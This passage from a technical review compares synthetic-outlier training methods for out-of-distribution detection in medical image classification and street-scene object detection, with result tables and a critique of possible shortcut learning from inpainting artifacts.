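An inlier with an energy of −15 adds 25 to the first term, and an outlier with an energy of −10 adds 9 to the second. The table shows AUROC averaged over the ten datasets. Generalized ODIN is a version of ODIN that needs no outliers for tuning, and NDA is an earlier method that uses outliers in pixel space.

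| Method | Synthetic inliers | Synthetic outliers | Different kind of image | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized ODIN | None | None | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| VOS | None | Features | 67.6 | 58.0 |
| NDA | None | Pixels | 89.8 | 59.9 |
| *Know Your Space* | Features | Pixels | 98.5 | 86.5 |

On average, VOS did worse than using no outliers at all, plausibly because medical classes differ in small details, so an unusual feature vector may represent an unusual patient with a known disease. Training the network to reject such vectors would then make the boundary too tight. The paper's own explanation is that outliers in feature space lack variety. Neither account is certain, and the experiments include no natural photographs, so they can't show whether the difference comes from the medical data or from the networks or settings.

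The method seems to need both its feature-space inliers and its pixel-space outliers. On ISIC2019, the inliers alone gave an average AUROC of 72.2% and the outliers alone (NDA) gave 77.3%, while the full method reached 91.8%. The case for pixel outliers over feature outliers (VOS) is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports 77.3% for NDA and 61.5% for VOS when each is combined with pixel-space inliers, but its detailed results give these values for NDA and VOS without the added inliers. With the inliers, the two are almost level at 77.9% and 77.1%.

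The gain on novel classes also depends on which classes count as novel. For skin lesions, the average includes photographs of healthy skin, on which the new method has a clear lead. On the three lesion types left out of training, the new method scored 74.0% and VOS scored 75.0%.

Some of the detector's success may come from differences in the source of the images. Narayanaswamy and colleagues also trained it on breast tissue from several hospitals and tested it on tissue from a new one. Although the classes were the same, the detector separated the new hospital's images with an AUROC of 87.4%, compared with 43.4% for VOS. A clinic may want such a warning, but the detector is responding to covariate shift. A detector this sensitive to the hospital could also flag images from another collection as "novel" because of their source.

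The damaged images are useful training outliers even though they don't look like a new disease, just as incoherent GAN images helped classifiers of ordinary photographs. The study didn't train any detector on natural outliers, so how the two kinds compare is unknown.

### Painting outliers into street scenes

An object detector has to draw a box around an object before it can name the object. If it draws no box around a mattress on the road, the mattress has no score to compare with a threshold. AUROC and FPR95 leave out such missed objects, so benchmarks use average precision (AP), which combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right. A box is right if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is large enough.

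The AP values below are averages over ten overlap thresholds, from 50% to 95%. For example, a box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width has an overlap of 60%, so it meets three of the ten thresholds.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, present SynOE-OD, which works in four steps:

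1. ChatGPT lists 90 objects that would be unusual in a street, such as a penguin or a sofa.
2. Stable Diffusion paints one of them over a known object or onto an empty patch of road.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, draws a tight box around the new object. If Stable Diffusion has painted another car over a car, the method restores the original photograph. If Grounding DINO finds nothing, the method discards the box.
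4. An ordinary detector trains on these images with one extra class for outliers.

The main training set has 10,702 street images with 15,604 synthetic outliers. The next table gives AP on the OoDIS benchmark, for which the training set also included images from German cities. The baseline is an existing detector that uses text prompts to search for unusual objects.

| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
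|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts, no outlier training | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with ResNet-50 | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR with Swin-L | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

The gain is largest on Fishyscapes, but *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes that benchmark as objects cut out and pasted into street scenes. If OoDIS uses such images, a detector trained on edited pictures may have an advantage there. Results on RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly are more reliable evidence of how well training on generated outliers transfers to real ones.

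VOS does badly here as well. Ilyas and colleagues retrained it on the same street images, without the painted objects, and it found 16 of the 557 obstacles in RoadObstacle, while SynOE-OD found 474. Virtual outliers only train the network to label boxes, so they can't help with objects that the detector doesn't draw a box around.

Grounding DINO supplies the training boxes, so part of a DINO-DETR detector's success might come from what Grounding DINO had already learned rather than from the painted objects. But Grounding DINO also improved with this training, from 48.3 to 54.3 on RoadObstacle and from 19.5 to 29.3 on RoadAnomaly. The study includes no version trained on natural outliers, so it can't show whether photographs of real obstacles would work better.

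### Which concepts, and how many

Twenty of ChatGPT's 90 objects, including tyres, cardboard and several animals, also occur in the test sets. Ilyas and colleagues removed these and trained again. For comparison, they removed 20 others that appear in no test set. For Grounding DINO, the table covers only RoadAnomaly and LostAndFound, another collection of small road hazards.

| Detector | Objects removed | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
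|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR, ResNet-50 | None | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| DINO-DETR, ResNet-50 | 20 in the test sets | 47.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| DINO-DETR, ResNet-50 | 20 others | 48.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |
| Grounding DINO | None | – | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| Grounding DINO | 20 in the test sets | – | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| Grounding DINO | 20 others | – | 27.7 | 25.1 |

Removing the unrelated objects hurts Grounding DINO slightly more than removing those in the test sets, which suggests that variety helps it more than training on the test objects. The test objects seem to matter a little for DINO-DETR. Its performance on RoadObstacle falls by 1.5 points without them and by 0.4 without the unrelated objects, while repeated training runs differ by only about 0.1.

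DINO-DETR got most or all of the gain from training on outliers with only a quarter of the edited images. On RoadObstacle, it scored 12.0 without outliers, 46.4 with a quarter of them and 48.7 with the full set, so the quarter gave 94% of the gain. The quarter gave 91% of the gain on LostAndFound and all of it on RoadAnomaly. AP on known objects fell by 0.4 points with a quarter of the outliers and by 1.7 with all of them.

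Labelling errors do far more damage. AP on RoadObstacle was 46.9 when the training boxes fitted the new object, but 1.3 when they kept the outline of the object it replaced. Stable Diffusion also painted another car in 1,307 (13%) of 9,952 attempts to replace one. Restoring the original photographs raised AP for cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

### The edited region as a shortcut

Inpainting leaves the rest of the street unchanged, but the generator's artifacts then appear exactly where the outlier is. SynOE-OD enlarges small crops to 512 pixels for Stable Diffusion and pastes the edited crops back into the photograph, which could leave a seam or a change in sharpness. A detector could learn to draw a box around any region with these flaws.

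An earlier method for finding road obstacles, described in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), had a related problem. The obstacles pasted into its training images had sharp edges, and the network became too sensitive to fine texture. It then raised false alarms on road surfaces rougher than those in its training images. A shortcut can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed outliers.

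*Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) presents SyncOOD, which also paints new objects over known ones. GPT-4 suggests objects of similar size and use, such as a mannequin for a person, and the method removes any suggestion that matches a test category. SyncOOD then trains a small network on the features of an existing detector, so unlike SynOE-OD, it can't recover objects that detector doesn't draw a box around.

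The table gives FPR95 on real objects, with the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC as ID data. The last two rows vary SyncOOD's training images.

| Training outliers | MS-COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 47.5 | 51.3 |
| SyncOOD | 36.4 | 13.3 |
| SyncOOD, 2,000 samples | 37.8 | 13.9 |
| Entirely generated images | 52.0 | 20.7 |

As with SynOE-OD, a small number of outliers is enough. Entirely generated images work much worse than edited photographs, probably because they let the network use the background as a cue. SyncOOD's lead depends on the metric, since its AUROC on MS-COCO is 86.5%, compared with 88.7% for VOS.

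Neither paper tests whether its detector responds to the inpainting itself, and both remove images that could reveal such a response. SynOE-OD restores the photograph when Stable Diffusion repaints a known object, and SyncOOD discards edits whose features are too similar to the original. Keeping the 1,307 repainted cars in training with the label "car" would have taught the detector that a trace of Stable Diffusion doesn't make an object an outlier.

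SynOE-OD finds 85% of the real objects in RoadObstacle. The photographs are unedited and lack the trace, so the detector cannot be relying on it alone. It may still rely on the trace in part and miss real objects that it would otherwise have found.

A direct test would use Stable Diffusion to replace cars with generated cars, and empty road with generated empty road, in held-out photographs. If the detector flags 2% of the original cars as outliers but 40% of the generated ones, it has learned to respond to the edit. Boxes around generated empty road would point to the same problem, since there is no object there to detect.
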